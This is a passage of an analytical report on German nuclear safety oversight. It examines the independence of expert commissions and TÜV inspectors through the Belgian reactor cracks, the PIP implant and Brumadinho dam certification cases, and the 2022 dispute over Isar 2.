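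Lothar Hahn's later career suggests that at least one of the critics was more than a political appointee. By 2005 he was the technical and scientific director of GRS, and according to GRS (2005) he became chairman of the OECD's committee on the safety of nuclear installations that December. The GRS post alone would prove little, since Trittin was the minister for most of those years and the federal government had a large say in GRS appointments. The OECD chairmanship is better evidence because it required the confidence of regulators from countries that had no plans to give up nuclear power.

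### The three states' commission

In October 1999 Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and Hesse, all governed by conservatives, set up their own advisory commission, the Internationale Länderkommission Kerntechnik (ILK). According to ILK (2001), it had ten members from Germany, France, the United States, Sweden and Switzerland. Its secretariat was at the Bavarian environmental protection office in Augsburg. Foreign members were less likely to have obligations to a German political party, but the founding states also assigned the commission's work.

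ILK (2000), signed by its chairman Josef Eibl, examined the federal government's reasons for leaving nuclear power and found no technical or scientific reason to leave. It pointed out that German plants had run for 590 reactor-years by the end of 1999 without radiation harming anyone's health. Reportable events and unplanned shutdowns had become less frequent, and operators had added emergency measures that the original licences did not require.

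The operating record was weaker evidence of safety than it sounded. In Phase A of the German Risk Study, GRS had estimated one core melt in roughly 11,000 reactor-years. Even if the true frequency were ten times as high, the chance of no core melt in 590 reactor-years would still be nearly 60 per cent. Such a short record could not distinguish safety from luck, so the ILK's argument rested mainly on the improvements to the plants and on risk analyses.

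The commission said it would leave energy policy aside and not examine alternatives systematically. It nevertheless concluded that no ecologically adequate alternatives were in sight, particularly because of carbon dioxide emissions. It thus presented a political conclusion as a scientific one, which is what conservatives accused Trittin's experts of doing.

The ILK's report stated that many of the safety modifications the operator had applied for at Biblis had not yet been carried out, which was awkward for Hesse, one of the ILK's sponsors. The report appeared in July 2000, after the federal government had agreed the nuclear exit with the electricity companies.

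### Advice from the new commission

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new RSK had to consider what would happen if terrorists flew a large airliner into a reactor, a question that GRS had left out of the German Risk Study. DW's *How Safe are Germany's Nuclear Reactors* (2001) reports that the commission doubted whether any German reactor would withstand this. Protection varied from plant to plant, and the question could not be settled without tests. The operators did not welcome this, but a commission of industry engineers might well have said the same, since nobody had designed the older plants for such a threat.

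The statutes limit members to two three-year terms, so most of Trittin's appointees should have left before the Fukushima disaster in 2011. The requirement to cover the whole range of opinion still applied. The commission's later work is therefore a better test of the 1998 rules than of his appointees.

The RSK discussed its post-Fukushima review of German plants at four meetings, the first on 30 March and the last from 11 to 14 May. One member stayed away from all of them after speaking to the chairman, evidently because of a possible conflict of interest. Six weeks can hardly have been enough for new calculations on 17 reactors. The review found German plants better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been. This finding did not give the government a technical justification for closing eight reactors, as it wanted to, but parliament closed them anyway.

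### The cracked reactors in Belgium

In 2012 inspectors found several thousand cracks in the pressure vessels of two Belgian reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2, which is near the German border. After an RSK opinion in April 2016 left safety questions open, Germany's environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, asked Belgium to shut both reactors down until it had answered them, but Belgium refused.

The RSK then examined the Belgian evidence further. A working group formed in February 2017 drafted an opinion, the committee on pressure-retaining components discussed it in April 2018, and the full commission adopted it unanimously on 23 May. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahmen der Reaktorsicherheitskommission und des Bundesministeriums für Umwelt, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2018) gives the government's account.

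The ministry had asked the RSK only whether the Belgian nuclear authority had soundly proved that the vessels would hold. The RSK found it plausible that the cracks were flakes, which form when hydrogen is trapped in steel during manufacture. Flaws present since manufacture are less alarming than those that appear during operation. The RSK still saw an open question about the calculations because too few experiments had tested the methods for fields of neighbouring cracks. Belgium agreed to further tests with a French research body and the materials testing institute in Stuttgart.

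A newspaper in Aachen reported that the Belgian reactors were safe, and an unnamed ministry official told the paper that there was no longer any justification for demanding their closure. Rudolf Wieland, the RSK's chairman, later said that neither he nor the commission had made any statement on whether continued operation was safe. The commission's opinion covered only one proof, and neither the question it was asked nor its answer supported a general verdict on the two power stations.

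Critics within the regulatory system included Gerrit Niehaus, the head of nuclear supervision in Baden-Württemberg, who said that such a body should do more than work through the studies put in front of it. The ministry replied that what he wanted was not among the commission's tasks under its statutes. That was a fair defence of the commission, but it did not explain why the ministry had not asked anyone to assess the wider risk.

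In an open letter, .ausgestrahlt's *Belgische Rissereaktoren bleiben brandgefährlich* (2018), the campaign group and eleven other organisations attacked both the reasoning and the membership. Their technical arguments varied in strength:

- A materials scientist at Leuven, René Boonen, had calculated that the steel never contained enough hydrogen to produce so many flakes. If he was right, the commission's explanation was wrong.
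- Inspectors had found more cracks in 2014 than in 2012, and more again in 2016 and 2017. This could mean that cracks were forming during operation, but more sensitive inspections would also find more.
- A vessel with such flaws from the start should never have passed its acceptance test. Even a correct explanation by the RSK would leave this objection standing, and the German government answered only that the licence was a matter for Belgium.

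The letter also objected that two members of the pressure components committee worked for Framatome. Framatome's factory at Lingen supplied fuel to the Belgian plants, and its parent company, EDF, part-owned the two reactors. The government replied that no Framatome employees had belonged to the working group or attended the final vote, and that it saw no sign of bias. But Framatome employees had attended the committee meeting on the draft.

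The statutes offered little help because they centre on members who are party to a licensing or supervisory procedure, and a supplier's employee can have a lot to lose without being a party. Asked when the ministry had last excluded a member for bias, the government could name only two cases since 2010, and in both the member had stayed away from the discussion.

The full commission also included Uwe Stoll and Ulrich Waas, who had both worked for many years for Areva, Framatome's predecessor. The Left Party asked whether they had taken part in the final vote. The government's answer was about current employees and left the question open. By then Stoll was technical and scientific director of GRS, the post that Hahn, one of the 1999 critics, had once held.

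The government said the commission included staff from the TÜVs, GRS, the Physikerbüro Bremen and the Öko-Institut, together with professors, operators and manufacturers. A unanimous vote from such a group should reassure a ministry more than the same vote from the old RSK. The remaining doubts appeared in the text as open questions, and no member is recorded as voting against it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the critics were fully convinced or had settled for a reservation in the wording.

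The campaigners of 2018 wanted the ministry to start again with scientists whose independence was beyond doubt. The government replied that people often acquire the relevant expertise, and keep it up to date, by working in the industry. Trittin's statute had required a range of opinions, but the campaigners cared much more about who paid the people holding them.

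## The TÜV groups after their regional monopolies

In 1959 the Bavarian government treated competition between inspectors as a danger to their impartiality. Since the 1980s, Germany and the European Union have opened most of the TÜVs' work outside nuclear power to competition, and the inspected company now often chooses and pays the body that checks it, an arrangement called client-paid certification. In nuclear supervision the ministry still appoints the expert. Two disasters involving TÜV companies abroad, one with breast implants and one with a dam, allow a comparison of the two arrangements.

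### How the territories ended

The inspection districts of 1938 ceased to matter in one line of business after another. Competitors entered the vehicle inspection market during the 1980s and 1990s, and Dekra, GTÜ and KÜS now inspect cars too. Germans still speak of taking the car "to the TÜV" even when they use one of these competitors.

European product law opened a much larger market. Manufacturers of many risky products need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) sets out the rules for medical devices. Under the 1993 directive, a manufacturer could apply to any suitable notified body "of its choice". Products with a valid certificate could be sold throughout the single market, so a German TÜV could win customers in France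 and lose German customers to foreign rivals.

In the 2000s, new rules also let owners of lifts, boilers and pressure vessels choose among approved inspection bodies. Until then, they had long had to use the TÜV responsible for their region. The last transitional restrictions expired at the end of 2007. An owner who disliked a strict inspector could now hire a different one, which had been very difficult under the Bavarian ordinance.

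Accreditation is meant to stop inspectors from competing by being lenient. Since January 2010, EU law has required each member state to have a single national accreditation body. Germany's is the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle (DAkkS), which replaced several competing accreditors. Its assessors check whether a laboratory or certifier has competent staff, sound procedures and enough independence, and they return at intervals.

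This is a good way to exclude incompetent firms. It is less likely to expose a competent auditor who avoids an awkward question, because the records of a lenient inspection can look much like those of a strict one. When TÜV Rheinland certified the breast implants, notified bodies for medical devices already had to meet criteria for independence and scientific expertise and carry liability insurance.

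### Three large groups

The TÜVs responded to competition by merging. TÜV Rheinland merged with the TÜV for Berlin and Brandenburg in 1997 and with the one for the Palatinate in 2003. TÜV NORD took its present form as a stock corporation in 2004, and its three shareholders are the associations for the north, the Ruhr, and Hanover and Saxony-Anhalt. TÜV SÜD is the third large group. Smaller TÜVs remain in Saarland and Thuringia, and TÜV Hessen belongs to TÜV SÜD (55 per cent) and the state of Hesse (45 per cent).

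The number of groups nearly fell to two. TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD agreed to merge in 2007 but called it off the same year, citing integration problems and the conditions competition law would have imposed. In 2008 TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland announced a merger, but they abandoned it by August, again because of competition law.

The old associations still exist as owners of the TÜV companies. TÜV Rheinland's association holds all the shares in its company. At TÜV SÜD, an association holds 74.9 per cent and a foundation the rest. A TÜV association must own at least 25.1 per cent of any company with TÜV in its name, enough to block major changes under German company law. The groups therefore have no stock market investors demanding higher dividends. They still earn profits and compete for growth, whereas the ordinance of 1959 barred Bavaria's inspection organisations from running a business for profit.

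TÜV Rheinland's revenue rose from 1.97 billion euros in 2017 to 2.71 billion in 2024. Over the same period the share earned abroad grew from 45 to 52.4 per cent, and about 16,400 of its 25,900 employees now work outside Germany. TÜV SÜD had revenue of 2.7 billion euros in 2021, around 40 per cent of it from abroad. TÜV NORD is smaller, with just over 11,000 employees in 2020.

### What changed for nuclear work

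The Atomic Energy Act had never tied a ministry to its regional TÜV, and the end of the territories made it easier to choose another expert body. In 2023, Baden-Württemberg chose TÜV NORD EnSys from Hamburg to investigate events at plants in TÜV SÜD's home region. But the mergers reduced the choice, because a ministry that doubts one TÜV can no longer ask another that has merged with it. If the 2008 merger had gone ahead, only two of the large groups would have remained.

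The groups also sell inspections, certificates and training to industry, including energy companies. An operator can therefore be a TÜV's customer for its conventional power stations while the same group provides the expert opinion on its reactor. The nuclear contract may be worth far less than the rest of the business. The one at Brunsbüttel brought in 214,000 euros, which would be a tiny share of revenue for a group that earns billions. A large group can afford to lose such a contract and does not need to please the ministry to keep it, but it has more to lose if it annoys a big industrial customer.

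The groups and the ministries try to keep the two kinds of business apart. TÜV NORD does its nuclear work in a separate company, EnSys, which signs its own contracts with the ministries and is bound by the usual contract terms on independence. Baden-Württemberg's disclosure rule for bidders lets officials see where a conflict of interest might arise.

These rules protect the engineers who write an opinion better than they protect their company. A parent group can influence a subsidiary's budget, staffing and managers without interfering in its calculations. Legal separation may also shield the parent from its subsidiary's mistakes, and TÜV SÜD has relied on this separation in the dispute over the Brumadinho dam. However, none of the disputes over Mülheim-Kärlich, Kalkar or Lingen centred on pressure from a parent group.

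### The implants from PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and chose TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had to assess PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures from design to final inspection, and check periodically that PIP followed them. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the design documents. It approved the quality system in 1997, renewed the approval three times, and certified the design in March 2004.

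By then the implants no longer matched the design. According to the criminal investigation, PIP had started filling them with an unapproved silicone gel in October 2002. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. Courts later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

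Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. According to the German court that referred the case to Luxembourg, TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court thought that the certifier's work was not meant to protect patients and that announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious.

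In February 2017 the EU judges ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. It did have to be alert, and if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the notified body's involvement is meant to protect the end users, contrary to the German appeal court's view. National law would determine whether patients could claim damages.

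The ruling has a practical weakness, because a certifier that does not read a manufacturer's records is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to read them. The duty to be alert has little effect unless the auditors look closely at something during their ordinary visits.

The French courts found that TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department. In its *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, relied on the auditors' own statements that they had done so. PIP's purchases of the approved gel had fallen sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, yet it made around 20,000 of the implants that should have contained it. The judges called this an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. The French and German courts therefore worked from different accounts of what the auditors had looked at, which may explain part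 of their disagreement.

TÜV Rheinland argued that the gap was far from obvious, because an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel among many raw materials, compare them with the output of one type of implant and allow for stocks. An auditor would have had reason to do this only if they already suspected something. TÜV Rheinland also cited French official figures that put the rupture rate of PIP's implants between 2002 and 2007 at about 0.04 per cent, in line with other manufacturers. The first argument would be convincing for a few months without orders. It is weaker for a whole year without them, particularly since checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit.

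TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the company as a victim of a sophisticated fraud, and the criminal courts agreed. PIP gave the auditors extensive false documents. But a defrauded certifier can still have been careless, and the civil courts had to decide only whether TÜV Rheinland had been.

A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 over faulty PIP breast implants and ordered it to pay each woman an advance of 3,000 euros. An appeal court found no fault in 2015, according to DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants*. The Cour de cassation annulled that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, according to Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In another group of cases, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV Rheinland liable in February 2021. According to DW's *PIP breast implants*, over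 13,000 women were due compensation, and the judges dismissed about 6,200 claims for lack of evidence. The Paris court also found the company partly liable that May. Its lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, that this contradicted a ruling from Versailles four months earlier.

On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation decided these appeals together. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that it had definitively confirmed the certifier's liability, while TÜV Rheinland emphasised that the judges had quashed the appeal rulings in whole or in part and sent the case to Lyon. The decision on the Aix ruling partly supports both accounts. The judges accepted that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties, but found a contradiction in how the Aix court had dated the consequences. That court had blamed the company for PIP's use of the European mark from April 2001, although the fraud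 began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the missing gel in November 2004. On that reasoning, women who received implants before the November 2004 audit have a harder case.

Payments have risen since the courts began to assess individual injuries. In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of 16,555 euros, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The Spanish news agency EFE reported that on 29 January 2026 the Toulon court set final damages for 371 women, 341 of them British, at 6,000 to 47,000 euros each. Their lawyer expects a series of such decisions over two years.

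### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine owned by the company Vale near Brumadinho in Brazil. The mud killed 270 people, or 272 if two unborn children are counted. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable four months earlier.

Mine owners had to submit such a declaration to the national mining agency twice a year, and without it they had to stop using the dam. iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) reports the claimants' argument that a refusal would have led to evacuations, restrictions on the mine and warnings to the people living below it.

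The certification rested on a safety factor of 1.09, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is the ratio of a structure's strength to the load on it. A dam at 1.0 is on the point of failing, so at 1.09, overestimating the material's strength by 9 per cent would use up the entire margin. The court in Munich has appointed a professor of geotechnical engineering to judge whether 1.09 was enough.

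Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais say the stability report was false and the engineers knew of the risk. They cite internal emails from May 2018, which they read as suggesting that the Brazilian staff and a manager in Germany knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. They also say other certifiers had already pointed out risks at the dam. Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports the claimants' related allegation that employees worried the company would lose Vale's contracts if it refused to certify certain structures. If the courts accept this account, the engineers correctly judged the dam unstable, but commercial pressure kept that judgement out of the declaration.

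TÜV SÜD rejects the accusations. In TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*, the company says that the declarations complied with the law and technical standards, and that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued them. It cites a government inspection in November 2018 that found no safety problem. It adds that qualified engineers in Brazil prepared the declarations without the German parent's involvement. According to iG, the company argued in 2025 that nobody had conclusively established a causal link between the certification and the collapse.

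The dispute over the word "stable" matters because a standing dam is stable in one sense, but the people below it needed to know whether it would survive rain, ageing or an error in the calculation. The government inspection is weak support for TÜV SÜD unless the inspectors checked the dam's strength themselves, since they may have relied on the company's declaration.

By December 2026, no court had ruled on the company's responsibility:

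- **Civil case in Munich.** Some 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are claiming more than 600 million euros. The court applies Brazilian law and heard an expert on it in May. It began questioning engineers on 2 December, and iG expects a judgment in 2027.
- **Criminal investigation in Munich.** Prosecutors have been examining a complaint against a German manager for seven years. According to German media cited by Folhapress, they first collected evidence at TÜV SÜD's headquarters in 2024, and the case could run into the ten-year time limit. They blame its complexity and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents.
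- **Criminal cases in Brazil.** These concern intentional homicide and other offences. As Costa (2026), in *Brumadinho*, reported in June, the Superior Court of Justice was considering requests that could invalidate them.

A Brazilian court has also banned TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports of this kind in the country.

### Who could say no

The inspected company ultimately bore the cost of the checks in both cases, as it does in German nuclear supervision. The other arrangements differ.

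| | PIP implants | Brumadinho dam | German nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker | The manufacturer | The mine owner | The state ministry |
| Who paid | The manufacturer | The mine owner | The ministry, which recovers reasonable costs from the operator |
| Who set the scope | EU law set a minimum, and the certifier decided what else to do | Brazilian dam rules and the owner's contract | The ministry |
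| Who could overrule a favourable result | French authorities, once the implants were on sale | Brazilian authorities, through their own inspections | The ministry, before it signs, or the federal ministry by instruction |

PIP or Vale could have taken its business elsewhere after an unfavourable result. The Brazilian emails, if the claimants describe them correctly, show engineers weighing this threat. A nuclear operator cannot switch experts in this way, because the ministry hires the expert.

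TÜV Rheinland's certificate allowed PIP to sell its implants, and the stability declaration allowed Vale to keep using the dam. Neither needed an official's agreement to take effect. A TÜV's opinion on a reactor, by contrast, has no legal effect until a ministry acts on it. This adds a second check, but its quality depends on the officials who carry it out.

The comparison is limited because it starts with two notorious failures. The TÜVs issue huge numbers of certificates to paying clients, and most of what they certify causes no disaster. Two cases cannot show how often client-paid certification fails, or whether it fails more often than inspection on behalf of a ministry. The facts of the Brumadinho case are also still in dispute.

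PIP's fraud might have deceived a state-appointed expert as well, since a ministry could also pay for too few visits. The general expert at a German reactor was on site almost permanently, whereas TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times in about ten years. Some of the difference in reliability may therefore come from how often the inspectors visited rather than who appointed them.

A favourable opinion on a nuclear plant is also harder to check against later events. After women's implants ruptured and the dam collapsed, courts could ask what the certifiers had missed. Germany has had no reactor accident on that scale, but it has had so few reactors that this is only weak evidence that its rules for appointing experts work.

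## The 2022 dispute over Isar 2 and expertise after the phase-out

In 2022, Bavaria's nuclear authority hoped to keep the Isar 2 reactor running past its legal end date and asked TÜV SÜD, its regular expert, what that would take. TÜV SÜD found no obstacle, and critics accused it of bias. The authority's position was similar to that of PIP and Vale, which had hired the certifiers whose approval they needed.

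### Seven pages in a week

On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the federal environment and economics ministries advised against longer running times for German reactors. They expected little additional electricity, high costs, and legal and technical uncertainty. Bavaria disagreed and obtained two opinions of its own. In the first, *Laufzeitverlängerung für Kernkraftwerke*, the lawyer Raetzke (2022) concluded that parliament could extend the life of Isar 2 and allow Gundremmingen C, which had shut down at the end of 2021, to restart. He thought the existing licences would suffice and no environmental impact assessment was necessary.

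On 7 April, the day after Raetzke delivered his opinion, the state ministry commissioned TÜV SÜD to identify the specific technical measures Isar 2 would need to keep running and Gundremmingen C would need to restart. TÜV SÜD was to consider the subjects on which it already advised the ministry as an authorised expert in supervising the two plants. It based its answer on the plants' condition at the end of March.

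The seven-page answer, TÜV SÜD's *Bewertung der konkreten erforderlichen technischen Maßnahmen für einen Weiterbetrieb des KKI 2* (2022), is dated 14 April. It summarises the results and discusses only subjects that gave rise to technical measures, along with a few special questions. TÜV SÜD found that none of GRS's information notices required work at Isar 2 before the end of the year. It also estimated that the site's storage facility had room for spent fuel from at least five more operating cycles, the periods between refuellings.

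TÜV SÜD concluded that Isar 2 met the safety and security rules. The measures it had listed could be carried out during operation, without an extra shutdown. From a safety point of view, it had no concerns ("keine Bedenken") about running the plant after 31 December 2022.

### The missing safety review

Isar 2 had not had a full safety review since 2009. German law requires one every ten years, in addition to routine supervision. The reviewers examine the whole plant, using both fixed safety requirements and probabilistic safety analysis, and compare it with the current state of science and technology. The federal environment ministry, BMUV (2022), listed the last review dates of the six reactors that closed or were due to close in 2021 and 2022:

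| Reactor | Last review | Legal end date | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isar 2 | 2009 | 2022 | 13 |
| Emsland | 2009 | 2022 | 13 |
| Neckarwestheim II | 2009 | 2022 | 13 |
| Grohnde | 2010 | 2021 | 11 |
| Brokdorf | 2016 | 2021 | 5 |
| Gundremmingen C | 2017 | 2021 | 4 |

The operators of the first three plants had not broken the law, because an operator could skip the review due in 2019 if it made a binding commitment to stop generating power within three years. A reactor could therefore run for up to 13 years without a review before it closed.

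TÜV SÜD addressed the gap, writing that the missing review did not show that the necessary precautions against damage were no longer in place. This is logically correct, since an unreviewed plant need not be defective, but it leaves open whether a review would have found defects. BMUV objected that German experts are supposed to rely on evidence rather than expectations.

The gap was larger than the dates suggest, because the authorities had adopted new safety requirements for nuclear plants in November 2012, three years after Isar 2's last review. According to BMUV, the states agreed to them only after Bavaria had insisted on a sentence saying that their publication was no reason for a separate safety review. Bavaria thus helped to create the gap that its expert considered harmless in 2022, because the authorities checked the older plants against the new requirements only in part, when a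 particular event or modification gave them a reason. A complete check would have taken several years.

### Which standard applied

Much of the dispute was about what "safe" meant. The Act's test of current science and technology applies when an authority licenses a reactor. An authority supervising an existing reactor can usually intervene only if the reactor's condition could create a danger, and it has to consider the owner's property rights. A plant may therefore be safe enough to keep running but not meet the standard a ministry would require for a license today.

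BMUV conceded that continuous checks by the authorities and their experts ensured that the plants had no technical defects, but it denied that anyone had shown that the plants fully met the 2012 requirements. This contradicts TÜV SÜD's statement that Isar 2 met the safety rules, unless the company meant only the rules for routine supervision. TÜV SÜD could have removed much of the ambiguity by briefly explaining which standard it had used.

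The choice between the standards depended on a legal question outside engineers' expertise. Raetzke thought parliament would only be restoring a permission that the existing licences already supported. BMUV thought an extension would affect residents in much the same way as a new licence, so parliament would probably have to apply similarly strict requirements. It accepted that parliament has considerable discretion over which risks to tolerate, but objected to describing the earlier exit decisions as merely "political" because it thought this handed the decision to experts without a democratic mandate.

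Bavaria argued that the review served to improve plants beyond the necessary precautions and could take place while Isar 2 was running. BMUV cited a 2008 judgment in which the Federal Administrative Court held that measures required by the state of science and technology always belong to the necessary precautions. If a review during operation found a fault, the plant would already have been running with it.

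On 24 June Gerrit Niehaus, who had criticised the RSK in 2018 and now headed the federal department for nuclear safety, replied sharply to the Bavarian ministry. In *Gewährleistung der Versorgungssicherheit im Bereich Elektrizität* (Niehaus, 2022), he wrote that its safety assessment contradicted the principles of German nuclear supervision. He also urged it to supervise its plants according to constitutional and nuclear law, an unusual request from one nuclear authority to another.

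In March, the heads of the plant operators E.ON, RWE and EnBW had told the federal ministries that an extension made sense only with a less thorough safety review or without extensive retrofits. They also wanted the federal government to act somewhat like an owner, with control over the procedure and the costs. They were not seeking an extension, so they had reason to stress the difficulties. But they would hardly have asked for these conditions if they had been sure that a full review would find nothing expensive.

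BMUV answered TÜV SÜD's assessment of Isar 2 by citing the law, the review dates and the companies' statements, not a competing assessment from GRS or the RSK. It also warned that staff planning was based on closure and that a sudden change would increase the risk of human error, but did not estimate by how much. Like Bavaria, the federal ministry, under a Green minister, had a political position to defend.

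### The charge of bias

The environmental movement criticised both the plan to keep Isar 2 running and TÜV SÜD's role as the expert. The physicist Oda Becker wrote a study of the risks for the environmental association BUND, *Risiken einer Laufzeitverlängerung* (Becker, 2022), which has a section on TÜV SÜD's assessment. BUND's Bavarian branch presented the study in *Weiterbetrieb des AKW Isar 2 ist nicht genehmigungsfähig* (2022), saying that running Isar 2 any longer faced numerous technical and legal obstacles and that the plant could not be licensed.

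Greenpeace commissioned a legal opinion that questioned TÜV SÜD's independence. In *Umweltverbände* (2022), a joint press release by BUND Naturschutz and two other environmental groups, the lawyer Ulrich Wollenteit called TÜV SÜD biased.

Outsiders had reason to doubt TÜV SÜD's impartiality. The company had inspected Isar 2 for years, so a harsh verdict would have cast doubt on its own earlier work. It also had a financial interest in an extension, because an operating reactor needs more inspection than one being dismantled. Its client was openly campaigning for the answer it received and put the letter on its website next to Raetzke's opinion.

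None of this shows that the engineers wrote anything they did not believe. They knew the plant better than almost anyone else, and BMUV, their strongest critic in government, agreed that it had no technical defects. The operator had not put pressure on them, since it was less eager than the Bavarian ministry to keep the plant running. The rules on appointing and paying experts offer little protection against an authority that wants a particular kind of inspector, whether lenient or severe.

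### Expert, question or client

Most of the fault lay with the client, the Bavarian ministry. As the supervisor of Isar 2, it should have been the first to ask what the missing review might have revealed. Instead, it commissioned a quick answer to a narrower question and used it in a political dispute. It could have asked TÜV SÜD what a full review would have to cover, how long it would take, and which of the 2012 requirements nobody had yet checked at Isar 2. TÜV SÜD could probably have answered within a few weeks, and the federal ministry would have found that answer harder to dismiss.

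A government in an energy crisis may reasonably want to know quickly whether a reactor needs repairs before it can run longer. The trouble began when people treated the answer as a general verdict on safety, as they had with the RSK's opinion on the Belgian cracks.

TÜV SÜD shares the blame because it invited this reading. It could have written that it knew of no defect that prevented continued operation, and that only a full review could establish whether the plant met the 2012 requirements. Instead it made the much broader statement that it had no concerns. No one may tell an authorised expert what to conclude, so the company could have insisted on the narrower wording even though its client would have liked it less.

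Isar 2 ran until 15 April 2023, according to *Kernkraftwerk Isar* (2023), an article in the nuclear trade journal atw. The additional 15 weeks were far shorter than the five operating cycles for which TÜV SÜD had found storage space. Such a short period could hardly have shown who was right about a longer extension, because a hidden weakness might matter only in a rare accident.

Parliament was still dealing with the missing review after the plant had closed. In November 2024 a Bundestag committee of inquiry prepared to question experts about the energy decisions of 2022. An expert opinion written for the hearing, the Bundestag's *Sicherheitsaspekte der Entscheidungsalternativen zum Primärenergiemix nach dem 24. Februar 2022* (2024), addresses whether the reactors could have continued operating without the review.

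### Experts without reactors

The end of nuclear power affects GRS and the TÜVs differently. GRS has 355 employees, according to its *Facts & figures*, about a tenth fewer than when it started in 1977. Its orders are worth around 50 million euros a year, slightly less than its 2015 revenue despite considerable inflation since then. Most of this money is public, so GRS did not lose a customer each time a German reactor closed.

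GRS also has work that does not depend on German power stations. It studies waste disposal, decommissioning and the protection of nuclear sites against attack, and 255 institutions in more than 40 countries use its simulation codes. But the total number of employees does not show how many can still assess an accident in a power reactor, because a company can replace a specialist in emergency cooling with one in waste storage and stay the same size.

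The TÜVs' nuclear work is tied much more closely to individual plants. They still assess dismantling, spent fuel stores, research reactors and the fuel factories, and framework agreements help them keep the staff for this work. But once the fuel has left a reactor, nobody needs an opinion on how its core would behave after a pipe break, and the engineers who wrote such opinions will retire or move to other fields.

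This may also narrow the ministries' choice of experts. Baden-Württemberg requires bidders to have recent comparable work, which keeps out novices, but fewer companies will be able to meet this condition as the plants disappear. The officials who replace the authorities' retiring specialists also have no operating German power reactor to learn on. If a ministry can no longer judge an expert opinion itself, it will have a greater need for a second expert at a time when fewer are available.

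### The commissions' appeal

In February 2026 the federal ministry's three advisory commissions, including the ESK, which advises on nuclear waste, issued their first joint appeal, *Kompetenzen für Sicherheit und Fortschritt* (SSK, RSK und ESK, 2026). They warned that Germany had been losing its knowledge base in radiological protection, reactor safety and waste management for years, and blamed a lack of public attention and shrinking funds for training young people.

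The commissions' best argument for keeping expertise in reactor safety is that Germany's neighbours are developing and building new reactors, and Germany needs people who can assess them independently of developers and operators. Germany could question the Belgian calculations in 2018 only because it still had specialists who understood pressure vessels. The war in Ukraine is another reason, since fighting can endanger nuclear plants and waste stores.

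The commissions asked the federal and state governments to provide long-term research funding, better experimental facilities and more university training, and to take joint responsibility for preserving skills. They also wanted the government to consistently carry out its existing plan for training nuclear safety specialists.

Many commission members work for the universities, research institutes and expert organisations that would receive the money. Their warning could still be right, since they are also the first to notice when nobody applies for a post. But they gave no figures for vacancies, retirements or students to show how urgent the problem is. They also listed so many uses for their knowledge, including cancer treatment, sun protection and radon, that a minister with a limited budget would struggle to see which skills are most at risk. Hospitals will train radiation specialists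 with or without nuclear power, but reactor safety specialists have far fewer employers outside the nuclear industry.

### The call for a restart

In June 2026, some former plant managers urged Chancellor Friedrich Merz, his economics minister and the leader of the Christian Democrats in parliament to bring the reactors back. The signatories of their letter included former heads of the Emsland, Biblis and Philippsburg plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). They called a restart technically feasible and thought it would help Germany keep its nuclear expertise. They said that enough qualified people were still available and that similar reactors were operating or under construction in countries such as Spain, Switzerland and Brazil.

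The managers wanted the government to stop the dismantling and change the Atomic Energy Act. They admitted that the operators had no interest in a restart under present conditions, but believed that only nuclear law was keeping other investors away. They based their case on a report by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could be modernised. The report assumed that dismantling would stop and preparations begin in January 2027.

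The managers know the plants well, but their knowledge can't replace an independent assessment. Only nine reactors kept their authorisation to generate power after 2011, so a list of 14 must include at least five that have been idle since then and last ran before the 2012 requirements existed. Any authority would face the Isar 2 question again, and it would be much harder to answer because the plants are partly dismantled and fewer specialists are available.

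Wolfgang Renneberg rejected the idea in an opinion that .ausgestrahlt published well before the managers wrote their letter. Renneberg (2025) thought no electricity company would apply to restart a closed reactor, because the application would be hopeless and hard to justify to shareholders. He also disputed Raetzke's argument that the old licences still counted.

Bavaria has meanwhile licensed the dismantling of Isar 2. In April 2025 its environment ministry found that a further project at the plant would have no significant environmental effects beyond those it had assessed for the first dismantling licence (StMUV, 2025).

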